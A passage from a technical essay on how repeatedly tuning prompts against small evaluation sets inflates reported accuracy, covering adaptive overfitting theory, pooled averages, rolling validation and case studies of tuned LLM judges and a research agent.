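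One way to repair the proof is to list every candidate that the developer might have written. On 75 tasks, a score can take 76 values, from none solved to all solved. After five scores there are $76^5$ possible histories, about 2.5 billion, and each could lead to a different sixth candidate. Including every possible candidate in the bound replaces $\ln k$ with roughly $k\ln(n+1)$, so the error bound grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

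This guarantee is very weak. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) point out in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* that a developer would get the same rate by splitting the $n$ tasks into $k$ batches and using each batch once. With 31 candidates and 75 tasks, each candidate would get only two or three tasks.

### Thirty-one random guessers

A simple procedure attains the $\sqrt{k/n}$ rate, so the rate isn't just the result of a crude proof. With 75 yes/no tasks and 31 guessers that answer at random, the procedure scores each guesser and reverses all the answers of any that scores below half. It then combines the 31 sets of answers by majority vote on each task.

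A random guesser's score on 75 tasks differs from 50% by 4.6 points on average. Reversing the answers of every guesser that scored below 50% therefore raises the average score to 54.6%. On any one task, the expected number of correct votes is $31 \times 0.546 = 16.9$, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The majority is right if at least 16 votes are right, which happens about 70% of the time, so the vote scores about 70% on the 75 tasks. On fresh tasks, each guesser's vote is still a coin flip, so the majority's true accuracy is 50%.

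In general the apparent accuracy is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right).$$

The quantity in brackets also appears in an appendix by Dwork and colleagues. In their example, an analyst checks the sign of each of $d$ meaningless variables, combines the variables using those signs, and finds an average correlation of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\sqrt{d/n}$, although no true correlation exists.

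| Random guessers | Score of the best one | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 59% | 50% |
| 31 | 62% | 70% | 50% |
| 125 | 65% | 85% | 50% |
| 501 | 68% | 98% | 50% |

Voting gives the fast growth until the score nears 100%, while picking the best guesser gives only the slow growth of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even though both columns use the same scores on the same tasks. All the guessers were fixed in advance and only the final vote depended on their results, so one adaptive step is enough to produce the fast growth.

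Blum and Hardt ran a version of this attack on a simulated competition that computed public scores on 4,000 of its 12,000 labels. Their version drops the below-average guessers instead of reversing them. The public score improved steadily while performance on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) reports a less contrived case, in which an analyst selects variables with help from a holdout and builds a classifier from them. The classifier looked accurate on the reused holdout even though the labels were random. The reusable holdout proposed there and Blum and Hardt's Ladder both address the problem by restricting what the scores reveal.

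### Whether real edits behave like an attack

Developers don't combine prompts by reversing the answers of the bad ones and taking a vote. The usual reply to the theory is that people edit prompts to improve them, and that an edit made for a sensible reason is unlikely to encode the correct answers to the evaluation split.

The attack also requires conditions that prompt tuning rarely meets. Its guessers make independent errors, and a vote can draw on a different set of guessers for each task. In the experiments of *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the best of seven alternative prompts solved every held-out example that any of the others solved, so a vote among them could not have beaten it. More possible answers also make the attack harder. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with $m$ equally likely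 answers per task, an attacker needs at least about $m$ times as many scores for the same bias. Their best attack on ImageNet, an image benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, gained about 3% from 5,000 scores. They think such a sophisticated attack is unlikely to happen by accident.

Repeated use of large test sets has caused little or no overfitting in several cases. Researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by the original procedures and reran the published models. Accuracy fell somewhat, but the models that led on the old tests also led on the new ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) summarizes these results as showing limited or no adaptive overfitting. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions and 3,600 public test items. Dwork and colleagues, however, cite other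 Kaggle competitions with significant gaps between public and final scores.

Two papers offer explanations for the mild cases. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts learn little from each score if they check only whether a new version is well above the previous best. In the example of the ten useless edits, the session's luck falls from 10 points to 3.3 if the developer keeps an edit only when it gains more than two tasks. Zrnic and Hardt model analysts who gradually forget. If the analyst carries a fraction $\lambda$ of what they know from one round to the next, the scorer can release results so that the error again grows with $\log k$, multiplied by a factor that depends on $\lambda$. This factor is inside the square root and, up to a constant, equals 1 at $\lambda = 0.5$, 22 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 458 at $\lambda = 0.99$.

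All this is a good reason not to treat $\sqrt{k/n}$ as a forecast, but it is less reassuring for prompt tuning than for image benchmarks, because prompt tuning uses more scores per example. Five thousand scores on 50,000 images is one score for every ten images, while 31 scores on 75 tasks is about four for every ten tasks. Information from earlier scores is also rarely lost in prompt tuning, because accepted edits stay in the prompt and optimisers like those Ding and colleagues tested keep a record of everything they have tried.

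The bias can also grow at the fast rate without an attacker, simply because someone keeps small gains. If $k$ useless edits of the earlier kind each affected a separate share of the $n$ tasks and together covered all of them, keeping the edits that raised the score would produce a bias of about $0.4\sqrt{k/n}$.

The theory also leaves out the most informative part of the loop, which is reading the failures. Its worst case assumes the developer sees only one number per candidate, but a developer who reads failures also sees which tasks went wrong and often the correct answers. On yes/no tasks, one run with each answer marked pass or fail reveals all 75 labels. Whether the next prompt uses that information depends on the person or model writing it.

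Some optimiser models overfit to the examples more than others. The optimisers in Ding and colleagues' experiments hard-coded a recurring correct answer choice on a mathematics benchmark. But in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, an optimiser working on AIME problems detected that its domain-specific additions were helping on training tasks and hurting on validation, and began to simplify its prompts. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 16 of 19 returned prompts contained no eight-word sequence from the benchmark examples. Of the 12 runs that improved on the validation examples, which had also guided the optimiser, nine also improved on test examples. Across the 17 edited prompts, the average test gain was about two-thirds of the validation gain, so most of the improvement was real, but a developer who reported the validation figure would have overstated it by about half.

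### Three campaigns to improve a judge of clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, document three tuning efforts in unusual detail. They studied software that drafts a doctor's note from a consultation transcript. A second language model, the judge, checks the note against the transcript and flags problems. Judges were poor at noticing omissions, so Fox and colleagues used GEPA to rewrite the judge's prompt.

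Each flawed note is a verified note with a known fact removed, and the verified note is its clean twin. Detection is the share of flawed notes the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean notes it flags. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its twin, with ties counting half, so a judge that cannot tell flawed notes from clean ones gets 0.5.

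The exploratory campaign used 79 notes from 22 consultations. Of these notes, 22 were clean and 19 had an omission. The same notes supplied both the failures that GEPA read and the scores used to choose among candidates. Starting from three prompts, the search ran for 40 iterations and scored 21 candidates in all. The winner detected 28.6% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 9.1%, within the 10% limit that Fox and colleagues had set.

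The winner had a detection rate of 23.0% and a false-alarm rate of 21.9% on data not used in the search, so it flagged flawed notes hardly more often than clean ones. The two detection figures are not quite comparable, because the 28.6% gives more weight to severe omissions and the 23.0% counts all omissions equally. The false-alarm rates are comparable, and selection on a small pool explains much of the difference between them. The 9.1% came from 2 false alarms on 22 clean notes. A judge with a true rate of 21.9% would flag two or fewer of 22 clean notes about 11% of the time, and the search had 21 candidates, any of which could have got such a result by chance.

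For the second campaign, Fox and colleagues enlarged the pool to 176 notes but drew them from the same 22 consultations. The search accepted one rewrite in 11 iterations. With the judge's usual eight judgements per note, that rewrite reached a paired discrimination of 0.418, against 0.685 for the prompt it was meant to improve, and Fox and colleagues kept none of it.

The third campaign, run on 14 August 2026, had a stricter design. GEPA could read the failures from 45 consultations and used another 20 to accept or reject candidates. The model that wrote the rewrites never saw those 20. The other 47 were a holdout, to be scored once per target at the end. The campaign had two targets: a checker that takes a list of facts from the transcript and looks for each in the note, and a judge that scores the whole note at once. Each search ran for 15 iterations.

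| Target | Consultations | Original prompt | Tuned prompt | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-fact checker | 20, used for acceptance | 0.792 | 0.844 | +5.2 |
| Per-fact checker | 47, held out | 0.801 | 0.779 | −2.3 |
| Whole-note judge | 20, used for acceptance | 0.615 | 0.688 | +7.3 |
| Whole-note judge | 47, held out | 0.622 | 0.626 | +0.4 |

The figures are paired discrimination on omissions. Neither gain survived.

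The 5.2-point gain was weak even on the tasks that produced it. The 20 acceptance consultations contained 48 pairs with an omission, and the two prompts performed differently on only 11 of them. The tuned prompt did better on 8 and the original on 3. A gain of 5.2 points on 48 pairs is 2.5 pairs, which is what a surplus of five amounts to if each difference was between a tie and a clear verdict. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 11 would be a coin flip, and 8 or more would favour the tuned prompt with probability

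$$\frac{165 + 55 + 11 + 1}{2^{11}} = 0.113.$$

Including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to $p = 0.23$. Two equally good prompts that disagreed on 11 pairs would therefore produce a split at least this uneven nearly one time in four.

Even that figure makes the tuned prompt look better than it should, because the prompt was the best of eight accepted candidates. If eight challengers were only as good as the original and each had an independent 11% chance of beating it by 8 to 3 or more, at least one would do so 62% of the time. The challengers were related, so the real chance was probably lower, but a result like this can be explained without any improvement in the prompt.

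Noise between runs alone could have produced the whole-note judge's gain. Fox and colleagues ran the original judge three times on the same held-out pairs and got 0.622, 0.649 and 0.531. The best and worst scores differ by 11.8 points, more than the 7.3 points gained on the smaller acceptance set.

The whole-note judge also shows that an improvement with a small p-value on the acceptance set may not hold on the holdout. On the acceptance set, the tuned prompt detected 12 of 48 omissions and the original detected 1 ($p < 0.001$). On the holdout, the tuned prompt detected 11 of 131 and the original detected 17. Part of this reversal may be because the search used one judgement per note and the final test used eight.

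The holdout results are also noisy. The 2.3-point loss comes from comparing the tuned checker with the best of the original checker's three runs. The loss is 0.7 points when compared with the average of those runs, 0.786. The 95% interval for the published difference runs from −7.4 to +2.7 points, so the holdout rules out a large improvement but does not show that tuning made the checker worse.

GEPA expanded the checker's prompt from 564 characters to 3,183. The longer prompt contained reasonable clinical advice, such as not to treat a suspected diagnosis as a confirmed one, and no leaked answers. On the held-out notes, it made the checker slightly stricter with both flawed and clean notes, and the gap between their average scores narrowed from 0.029 to 0.027.

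One of the campaigns produced a real improvement that its scores didn't show. The exploratory winner was a prompt that had the judge list the important facts in the transcript before checking the note, but every search ran the judge with its reasoning switched off and a short limit on its answers. When Fox and colleagues later gave the judge room to reason with the same prompt, paired discrimination on the held-out consultations rose from 0.546 to 0.669.

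## Averages that include the tuned splits

Fox and colleagues kept the scores from their acceptance and held-out consultations apart. If they had instead averaged the whole-note judge's gain over all 179 pairs with an omission, 48 from the acceptance set and 131 from the holdout, the gain would have been just over 2 points instead of 0.4. A single score computed over pilot splits and holdout together is called a pooled average. Developers with few tasks have an obvious reason to report one, because it uses every task they have.

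### How much bias is left after averaging

Let $\mu$ be the final pipeline's accuracy on fresh tasks, and let $w$ be the fraction of the evaluation tasks that lie in pilot splits. On those tasks its expected score is $\mu + b$, where $b$ is the mean bias. On the holdout its expected score is $\mu$. The pooled average therefore has the expected value

$$w(\mu + b) + (1-w)\mu = \mu + wb.$$

The bias of a pooled average is the share of tasks that the developer tuned on, times the mean bias on those tasks. Suppose the developer tuned on three of four equal splits, and the bias on those three is 8 points. Picking the best of ten equally good prompts on 75 tasks produces about that much bias. The pooled average is then 0.75 × 8 = 6 points too high, so a pipeline with a true accuracy of 70% has an expected reported accuracy of 76%.

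The same formula applies to clinical trials that test several treatments in a first stage, carry the most promising one into a second stage with new patients, and analyse both stages together. In *Adjusting for treatment selection in phase II/III clinical trials*, Khan, Kimani and colleagues (2022) give the bias of the combined estimate as the bias of the first-stage estimate multiplied by the first stage's share of the statistical information.

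*HarnessCompass* (2026) tunes an agent controller on only 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and reports one score for those 50, one for the other 450, and a pooled "Total" over all 500. Here $w$ is 0.1, so a bias of 8 points in the score on the tuned tasks would add only 0.8 points to the total, and readers can look at the held-out score instead. An unweighted average of the two percentages would give the 50 tuned tasks half the weight, and the same bias would add 4 points.

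It is easy to set $w$ too low. *Fewer Tokens, More Answers* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about driving scenes and compares learning rates on 400 of the 2,511 questions in its development set. That is 16% of the set, but a $w$ of 16% would be too low because the 400 questions cover the same 30 scenes as the rest, and a learning rate that happens to suit those scenes will do well on the other questions too. The paper points this out and does not call the larger set a test set. The problem can also extend to every split. Abouzahra's *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) acknowledges that it has no documented test set that stayed untouched through all the choices of training data.

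### One log and three averages

In the invented log below, a developer divides 100 tasks into four splits of 25 (A, B, C and D), tunes on A, then B, then C, and keeps D as a holdout.

| Split | First look | After tuning on the split |
|---|---|---|
| A | version 1: 15/25 | version 2: 20/25 |
| B | version 2: 17/25 | version 3: 20/25 |
| C | version 3: 17/25 | version 4: 19/25 |
| D | version 4: 17/25 | no tuning |

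A first-look score is the score of a version on a split before that split has influenced any change. The developer could report any of three accuracies from this log:

| Figure | Calculation | Result | What it describes | Likely error as an estimate for version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of final scores | (20 + 20 + 19 + 17)/100 | 76% | a mixture of versions 2, 3 and 4 | usually too high |
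| Holdout alone | 17/25 | 68% | version 4 | too high or too low by chance |
| Average of first-look scores | (15 + 17 + 17 + 17)/100 | 66% | the average of versions 1 to 4 | too low if tuning helped, too high if it did harm |

The 76% average combines scores from three versions of the pipeline. The 20 on A comes from version 2, the 20 on B from version 3, and the scores on C and D from version 4. Selection luck and edits aimed at particular failures make the three tuned scores too high, which raises the average. Versions 2 and 3 may also be worse than version 4, which would make the average too low as an estimate for version 4. The upward error will usually be larger late in tuning, when true improvements are small.

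The first-look scores are free of selection luck because of the order of events. The developer wrote version 3 using splits A and B and had never seen C. For version 3, the tasks in C are therefore as good as fresh, and the same holds for each version $V_j$ and its first-look score $X_j$:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_j \mid V_j] = \mu(V_j).$$

Each score is an unbiased estimate of its own version's accuracy, so the average of the scores is an unbiased estimate of the four versions' average accuracy. Its standard error is 4.7 points, compared with 9.3 for the holdout alone.

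Statisticians call this arrangement rolling validation. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) analyses a version in which each model learns from all the data so far and then predicts the next data point. *Large-scale linear hypothesis testing for high-dimensional online M-estimation* (2026) does the same with batches. Both use the running score to choose a model. A developer who wants to report the last version's accuracy has a further problem, because the early scores come from pipelines that have since been replaced.

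If the true accuracies of the four versions were 60%, 66%, 69% and 70%, the first-look average would have an expected value of 66.25%, which is 3.75 points too low for version 4. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, which describes prompts that extract permissions from consent forms, provides a real example of the same lag. The developers checked successive prompts on 89, 14, 281 and 104 forms. These add up to the 488 forms in the study, so each round apparently used new forms. On one difficult item, they counted 66, 13, 260 and 98 correct answers. The average over all 488 forms is 89.5%, but the final prompts got 94.2% on their 104 forms. The 94.2% is the better estimate for the final prompts, because the overall average includes the low first-round score, which came from instructions the developers later replaced.

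### Running the last version again

The developer in the invented log could run version 4 again on A, B and C, so that all 100 results came from one pipeline. This would also replace any lucky runs with new ones, which would be enough to remove the inflation if the edits never changed the chance of solving any task. But version 4 contains the edits that the developer kept because they worked on A, B and C, and those edits will mostly work there again.

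Cawley and Talbot measured this in a 2010 study of conventional classifiers. They tuned two settings of a classifier once on a whole dataset, then split the data into training and test parts, refitted the classifier with those settings and scored it. For comparison, they repeated the tuning inside each training part. On all 13 datasets, the error rate was lower when the settings had been tuned on the whole dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. Refitting the classifier did not remove the advantage because the settings kept what they call a partial "memory" of the test data, and a prompt can hold far more information about that data than two numbers can.

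Close agreement between repeated runs can also look like confirmation of a score. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* reports an experiment in which rerunning an unchanged prompt on the same 42 items changed one outcome, while an edited prompt changed ten. In another of its tests, on 64 legal questions, an optimiser's prompt raised the number of correct answers from 44 to 47 when the optimiser had not seen the questions, and to 61 when it had received them as feedback. Rerunning that last prompt would probably have given another score near 95%, which would be very little evidence of its accuracy on new questions.

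In the invented log, the edits made for B and C might break some of the fixes for A, so version 4 might get 18 on A where version 2 got 20. That would lower the pooled average a little, but there is no reason to expect the drop to equal the bias.

### What 25 held-out tasks can reveal

The holdout score of 68% is unbiased, but it cannot show the developer that 76% is too high. The 95% Wilson interval for 17 out of 25 runs from about 48% to 83%, so it contains both figures. Comparing the pilot splits with the holdout does not settle the matter either. The tuned scores add up to 59 out of 75, or 78.7%, which is 10.7 points above the holdout. The standard error of that gap is

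$$\sqrt{\frac{0.787 \times 0.213}{75} + \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{25}} \approx 0.105,$$

or 10.5 points. A gap of one standard error is common by chance alone. If the true bias were 8 points, a comparison of this size would give a statistically significant gap only about one time in nine, and in more than a fifth of cases the holdout would score higher than the pilot splits.

Developers sometimes treat a small gap as a sign that there is no bias. *WebFovea* (2026), on an agent that operates live websites, reports 52.0% on 25 local holdout tasks and 46.0% on the organisers' hidden set. It treats local scores as a reasonable guide for comparing versions because the 6-point gap is within one standard deviation. The gap is indeed that small, but 25 tasks are too few to tell a real 6-point difference from chance. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026)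 goes further, taking task completion of 0.433 on 11 development questions and 0.470 on 11 held-out ones as a sign that the system generalises without overfitting. The evaluators ran each question dozens or hundreds of times, but if difficulty ranged evenly from impossible to trivial, the difference between two sets of 11 questions would still have a standard error of 12 points.

Most of the holdouts in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) contain four to eight cases, so a single case changes the score by 12 to 25 points. The paper cautions that these holdouts show little beyond gross failure.

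A sharper check compares each version's score on the split that shaped it with its first-look score on the next split. Version 2 got 20 on A, which had shaped it, and 17 on B, which had not. Version 3 fell from 20 on B to 17 on C, and version 4 from 19 on C to 17 on D. The total loss is 8 tasks, or 10.7 points again, but now both sides of the comparison have 75 tasks. The standard error is about 7 points if the six scores are independent, and somewhat less in practice because the two scores on B share their tasks, as do the two on C. A difference of one and a half standard errors is better evidence of bias than the single holdout gives, though still not proof, and the developer can calculate it without any more runs.

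### Comparisons with an untuned baseline

Most readers care more about the improvement over a baseline than about the 76% itself. Suppose the untuned baseline has a true accuracy of 64% and the tuned pipeline has one of 70%, and the developer runs both on all 100 tasks. The baseline's expected score is 64%, because nobody selected it for doing well on these tasks. The tuned pipeline's expected score is 76%, so the expected reported gain is 12 points, twice the true gain of 6.

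Running both pipelines on the same tasks does not cancel the bias, because only the tuned pipeline benefits from selection luck. Pairing can also make a false gain look more convincing, because it narrows the error bar. Suppose the two pipelines are equally good and disagree on 20% of 100 tasks. The standard error of the difference is then 4.5 points. If the tuned pipeline's pooled average is 6 points too high, it will appear significantly better about 27% of the time instead of 2.5%.

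Tuning every competitor equally hard makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the biases equal. Cawley and Talbot examined a widely used evaluation protocol for 13 classification datasets, each with 20 or 100 splits into training and test data. The protocol tunes a classifier on only the first five training sets, takes the median of the five settings, and averages the test error over all the splits, including those five. Three classifiers performed about equally well when Cawley and Talbot tuned each one separately on every split. When they used the median protocol for one classifier and still tuned the other two on every split, that classifier scored significantly better than both. When they used the median protocol for all three, it still favoured that classifier more than the others.

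Reused data explains only part of this result, because the bias remained in a simulation where no test example had appeared in any tuning set. The median of five settings is a steadier choice than the settings from one tuning run, so it usually produced a better classifier. The classifier's score was fair for those settings but too high for the tuning procedure it was supposed to represent. Cawley and Talbot also found that the protocol helped most when the tuning method was least reliable, since taking the median then removes the most noise.

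The simplest remedy is to compare the pipelines only on tasks that influenced neither of them. In the invented log, that means also running version 1 on split D, which takes 25 more task attempts. *BT-APE* (2026), which studies prompts for classifying software requirements, uses 30% of its data to choose prompts and a separate 40% to compare its method with baselines. The baselines involve no selection, so the test data influenced neither side. For the third campaign, Fox and colleagues built the comparison into their software, which would write a new prompt file only if the tuned prompt beat its baseline on held-out data. The software wrote none, whereas a rule based on the acceptance set would have replaced the per-fact checker's prompt.

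Unequal effort on the systems being compared is a separate problem that a holdout does not solve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares its own controller for machine-learning engineering with controllers from other groups. Its authors worried that they had spent more effort debugging and configuring their own, so they tried tuning the others, but nothing changed the results by more than the noise between runs. If tuning had improved the other controllers, the performance difference in the original comparison would have been real, but the explanation for it would have been wrong.

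### Why the spread across splits is no error bar

In the invented log, an error bar calculated from the spread of the four split scores would be too small. The final scores are 80%, 80%, 76% and 68%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives a standard error of 2.8 points, so the developer might write 76 ± 2.8%. But 100 tasks at that accuracy would give a standard error of 4.3 points even for a pipeline fixed in advance.

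The calculation assumes that the four scores are independent measurements of the same thing, but they come from three versions, each of which inherits edits from the one before. The developer also worked on A, B and C until each score was about as high as it would go, which pushes those scores closer together. The three tuned scores alone average 78.7 ± 1.3%. More thorough tuning on each split tends to bring the scores closer still and shrink the error bar. The error bar measures only variation around the average, so it can't show that the average itself is too high.

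Other kinds of repetition have similar limits. *PhysAI-Bench* (2026), a test of decision-making for drones, acknowledges that intervals from repeated runs describe only the questions in the set. *Regimes* (2026), on an automatic method for improving an agent with long-term memory, repeated its experiment with five held-out sets of 100 questions drawn from one pool of 500. Some questions therefore appeared more than once. If the draws were independent, the 500 results would come from about 336 different questions. Because of this overlap, the paper relies mainly on the individual splits and treats the pooled p-value as descriptive.

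### The case for pooling

The best argument for a pooled average is that it is less noisy. An unbiased score from 25 tasks is still often off by 10 points. Adding 75 more tasks halves the typical error, which may be worth some bias. Other papers also use the whole benchmark, so doing the same makes scores easier to compare. Zhao and colleagues list their held-out subsets among the reasons their scores are not directly comparable with published ones.

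Mean squared error puts both kinds of error on one scale. It is the variance plus the square of the bias. For a true accuracy of 70%, the variance is 84 squared points for a 25-task holdout and 21 for all 100 tasks, so the comparison is between

$$84 \quad\text{and}\quad 21 + (0.75\,b)^2.$$

This treats the tuned scores as having ordinary sampling noise. Selection usually makes them vary less, which would favour pooling slightly more. The table shows square roots, in percentage points.

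| Mean bias on tuned splits | Bias of pooled average | Typical error, pooled | Typical error, holdout alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| 11.3 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| 16 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 9.2 |

By this measure pooling wins at 2 points of bias and also at 8. It starts to lose only at 10.6 points.

Both small and large gaps occur in practice. In the largest test suite of *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tuning raised accuracy by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The paper presents this as good evidence that the improvement generalises, but the held-out gain is only two cases, and one case more or fewer would have made it 15.8 or 5.3 points. The gap was much larger in *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked coding agents to improve other agents using 10 to 50 development cases. Over 25 runs, the average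 gain was 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 on held-out ones. At that gap of 11.3 points, the table shows that a small holdout is slightly better than pooling.

Medical statisticians have found the same trade-off. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2021), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, note that biased estimates often have a smaller mean squared error than unbiased ones. Bowden, Brannath and Glimm (2014), in *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean for two-stage drop-the-loser trials*, simulated trials that picked the best of six treatments and then tested it on new patients. When all six were equally effective and both stages equally precise, the estimate that pooled the two stages was too high by 0.89 of its nominal standard error. Its typical error was still slightly smaller than that of the most precise unbiased estimate, at 1.23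 nominal standard errors against 1.27. But those trials made only one selection, using half of the data, and a developer who repeatedly edits a prompt on three quarters of the tasks can easily build up more bias.

The break-even point has an awkward property. For $N$ tasks in total, pooling has the lower mean squared error when

$$b < \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N\,w(1-w)}},$$

and the right-hand side is also the standard error of the gap between the pilot splits and the holdout. Pooling is therefore worthwhile only when the bias is smaller than the noise in the very comparison that a developer would use to estimate it. The developer has to assume that the bias is small, because the log usually cannot show it.

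Larger splits make pooling less attractive if the bias does not shrink. With four splits of 100 tasks, the break-even point falls from 10.6 to 5.3 points. The bias from selection luck would also roughly halve, but the bias from rules written for particular tasks may not. In *HarnessCompass*, whether to pool hardly matters, because adding the 50 tuned tasks to the 450 others reduces the standard error at 70% accuracy only from 2.2 to 2.0 points.

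Mean squared error also penalizes an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally, but readers of a published accuracy may not consider them equally bad. With a bias of 8 points on the tuned splits, the pooled average is above the true accuracy about nine times in ten, and its usual 95% interval contains the true accuracy only about 70% of the time. Averaging across reports doesn't remove this bias. If ten teams each publish a score from a 25-task holdout, the average of the ten scores has a standard error of 2.9 points, but if they publish pooled averages instead, their average is still 6 points too high.

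Averaging first-look scores keeps much of the benefit of pooling without this problem. If the four versions have true accuracies of 60%, 66%, 69% and 70%, the first-look average tends to underestimate version 4's accuracy, with a typical error of 6.0 points. The pooled average has a typical error of 7.5 points at a bias of 8. Leaving version 1 out of the first-look average reduces its typical error to 5.6 points. The developer must decide which versions to leave out before seeing their scores, because dropping a version for scoring badly would be another selection step.

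## How large the measured gap is, and whether luck or memorised answers cause it

A pooled average does little harm if the bias on the tuned splits is 2 points and much more harm if it is 15, but a developer with 100 tasks usually cannot tell how large the bias is. Several groups have measured it by holding out more tasks than they tuned on or by repeating the tuning. The fairest way to measure the gap is to take the tuned prompt's gain over the original on the tuning tasks and subtract its gain on the held-out tasks.

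Comparing raw scores can mislead because one set of tasks may be harder. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the original prompts scored 62.5% on 24 development examples (15 correct) but 53.3% on 120 held-out ones. Nobody had tuned those prompts, so tuning cannot explain the 9-point drop.

### What luck and copied answers predict

A gap may come from selection luck or from content in the tuned prompt that helps only on the tuning tasks. The most obvious example of such content is a copied answer, but a narrow rule can have the same effect. For an object-counting task, *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the broad rule of listing each item before counting with the narrow rule of counting tomatoes as vegetables, not fruit.

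These explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone runs the tuned prompt again, and lucky runs behave differently from lucky tasks:

| Source of the excess | Same tasks, run again | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky runs | disappears | disappears |
| Lucky tasks: general edits that happen to suit this set | remains | disappears |
| Answers or rules written for particular tasks | remains | disappears, unless the same cases recur |

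Rerunning a tuned prompt on its tuning tasks can show that a high score came from a lucky run, but not whether it came from tasks that happened to suit the prompt or from answers copied into it. To check for copied answers, an experimenter can run the prompt with and without the suspect text on the tasks that text came from. If the text holds useful answers, removing it should lower the score. Knowing which tasks the optimiser read also helps, because many optimisers read failures on one split and receive only scores from another, so they cannot copy answers from the second split.

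### A research agent with an answer key in its prompts

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate luck from memorisation. Their agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. GEPA rewrote the agent's two prompts, one for an orchestrator that plans and writes and one for a researcher that searches. Each report gets a reward of 0 if its answer is wrong. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted average, between 0 and 1, of four checks: whether the cited links work, whether the sources are relevant, whether they support the claims, and whether the citations are numbered correctly. Language models judge relevance and support.

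GEPA used the agent's attempts at 24 training questions to rewrite the prompts, and another 24 validation questions to choose among the rewrites. The test set had a further 500 questions. The three sets covered 12, 12 and 254 topics, and no topic appeared in more than one set. The best of GEPA's six rewrites raised the reward from 0.672 to 0.874 on the validation set and from 0.702 to 0.781 on the test set. Lumer and colleagues then repeated the whole search twice with different random seeds.

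| Search | Validation gain | Test gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

All three test gains are clearly above zero, so the tuning worked, but the first search's validation gain overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6.

The winning prompts from the first search looked like an obvious case of memorisation, because they contained sections that paired training questions with their answers and source addresses, under titles such as "Known Benchmark Facts". One entry gave the number of languages for a particular model, and another gave a policy date for a central bank. These sections made up 52% of the words in the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of those in the researcher's.

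To test whether the key raised the reward, Lumer and colleagues ran the original and winning prompts once on each of the 24 training questions. The reward rose from 0.695 to 0.784, a gain of 0.090. They argue that if memorised answers had caused the validation gain of 0.202, the gain on these questions should have been about as large. Since it was close to the test gain instead, they conclude that the gap comes from selecting a prompt on a small set with a noisy judge.

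Twenty-four questions with one run each are too little data to support that argument. The change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across the test questions, so an average over 24 questions has a standard error of 0.065. The 95% interval around 0.090 therefore runs from about −0.04 to 0.22 and includes both 0.079 and 0.202.

The key also had little to improve. The original prompts and the winning prompts each led to correct answers on 22 of the 24 training questions. Perfect answers to the other two would have added only about 0.07 to the average reward. Some entries in the key did not match the dataset's answers.

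The smaller comparisons also don't settle whether memorised answers cause the gap. The gain was 0.089 on the 12 training questions from topics with memorised answers and 0.090 on the other 12, but the difference between two groups of 12 has a standard error of about 0.13. Lumer and colleagues also wrote 96 new questions on the training topics. The gain on these was 0.071 for topics with memorised answers and 0.154 for the rest. They read this as a sign that the memorised answers slightly hurt accuracy, but the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors.

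Their conclusion about the gap is probably still right, but for a simpler reason. The answer key covers only training questions, which share no topics with the validation questions, so the agent could not have got the answer to a validation question from the key. The split alone therefore rules out memorised answers as the cause of the high validation gain, without any rerun.

Ordinary luck would be enough to explain the gap. If the six rewrites had been equally good, with independent errors, the highest-scoring one would have scored about 0.06 above its true accuracy on 24 questions. The average gap over the three searches is 0.106, with a standard error of roughly 0.04. Some rewrites also built on earlier ones that had been selected partly by luck, which increases the bias.

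When Lumer and colleagues evaluated the validation set again, the winning prompts scored 0.850, down from 0.874 at selection, so noise between evaluations explains only about a fifth of the gap. The published components of the reward show that most of the excess gain on validation came from luck on three questions. Citation quality in the second evaluation improved by about 0.09 on validation and 0.08 on a 200-question sample of the test set. But the original prompts answered 21 of the 24 validation questions correctly and the winning prompts all 24, while correct answers on the test sample rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%. A prompt that answers 92.5% of questions correctly will get all 24 right about 15% of the time.

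So the particular set of questions was probably a major cause of the gap, and noise in the judge's scores a minor one. A side experiment also suggests this, because the gap did not shrink when the judges scored each report three times. It was 0.049, compared with 0.043 for a single scoring, although each figure averages only two searches.

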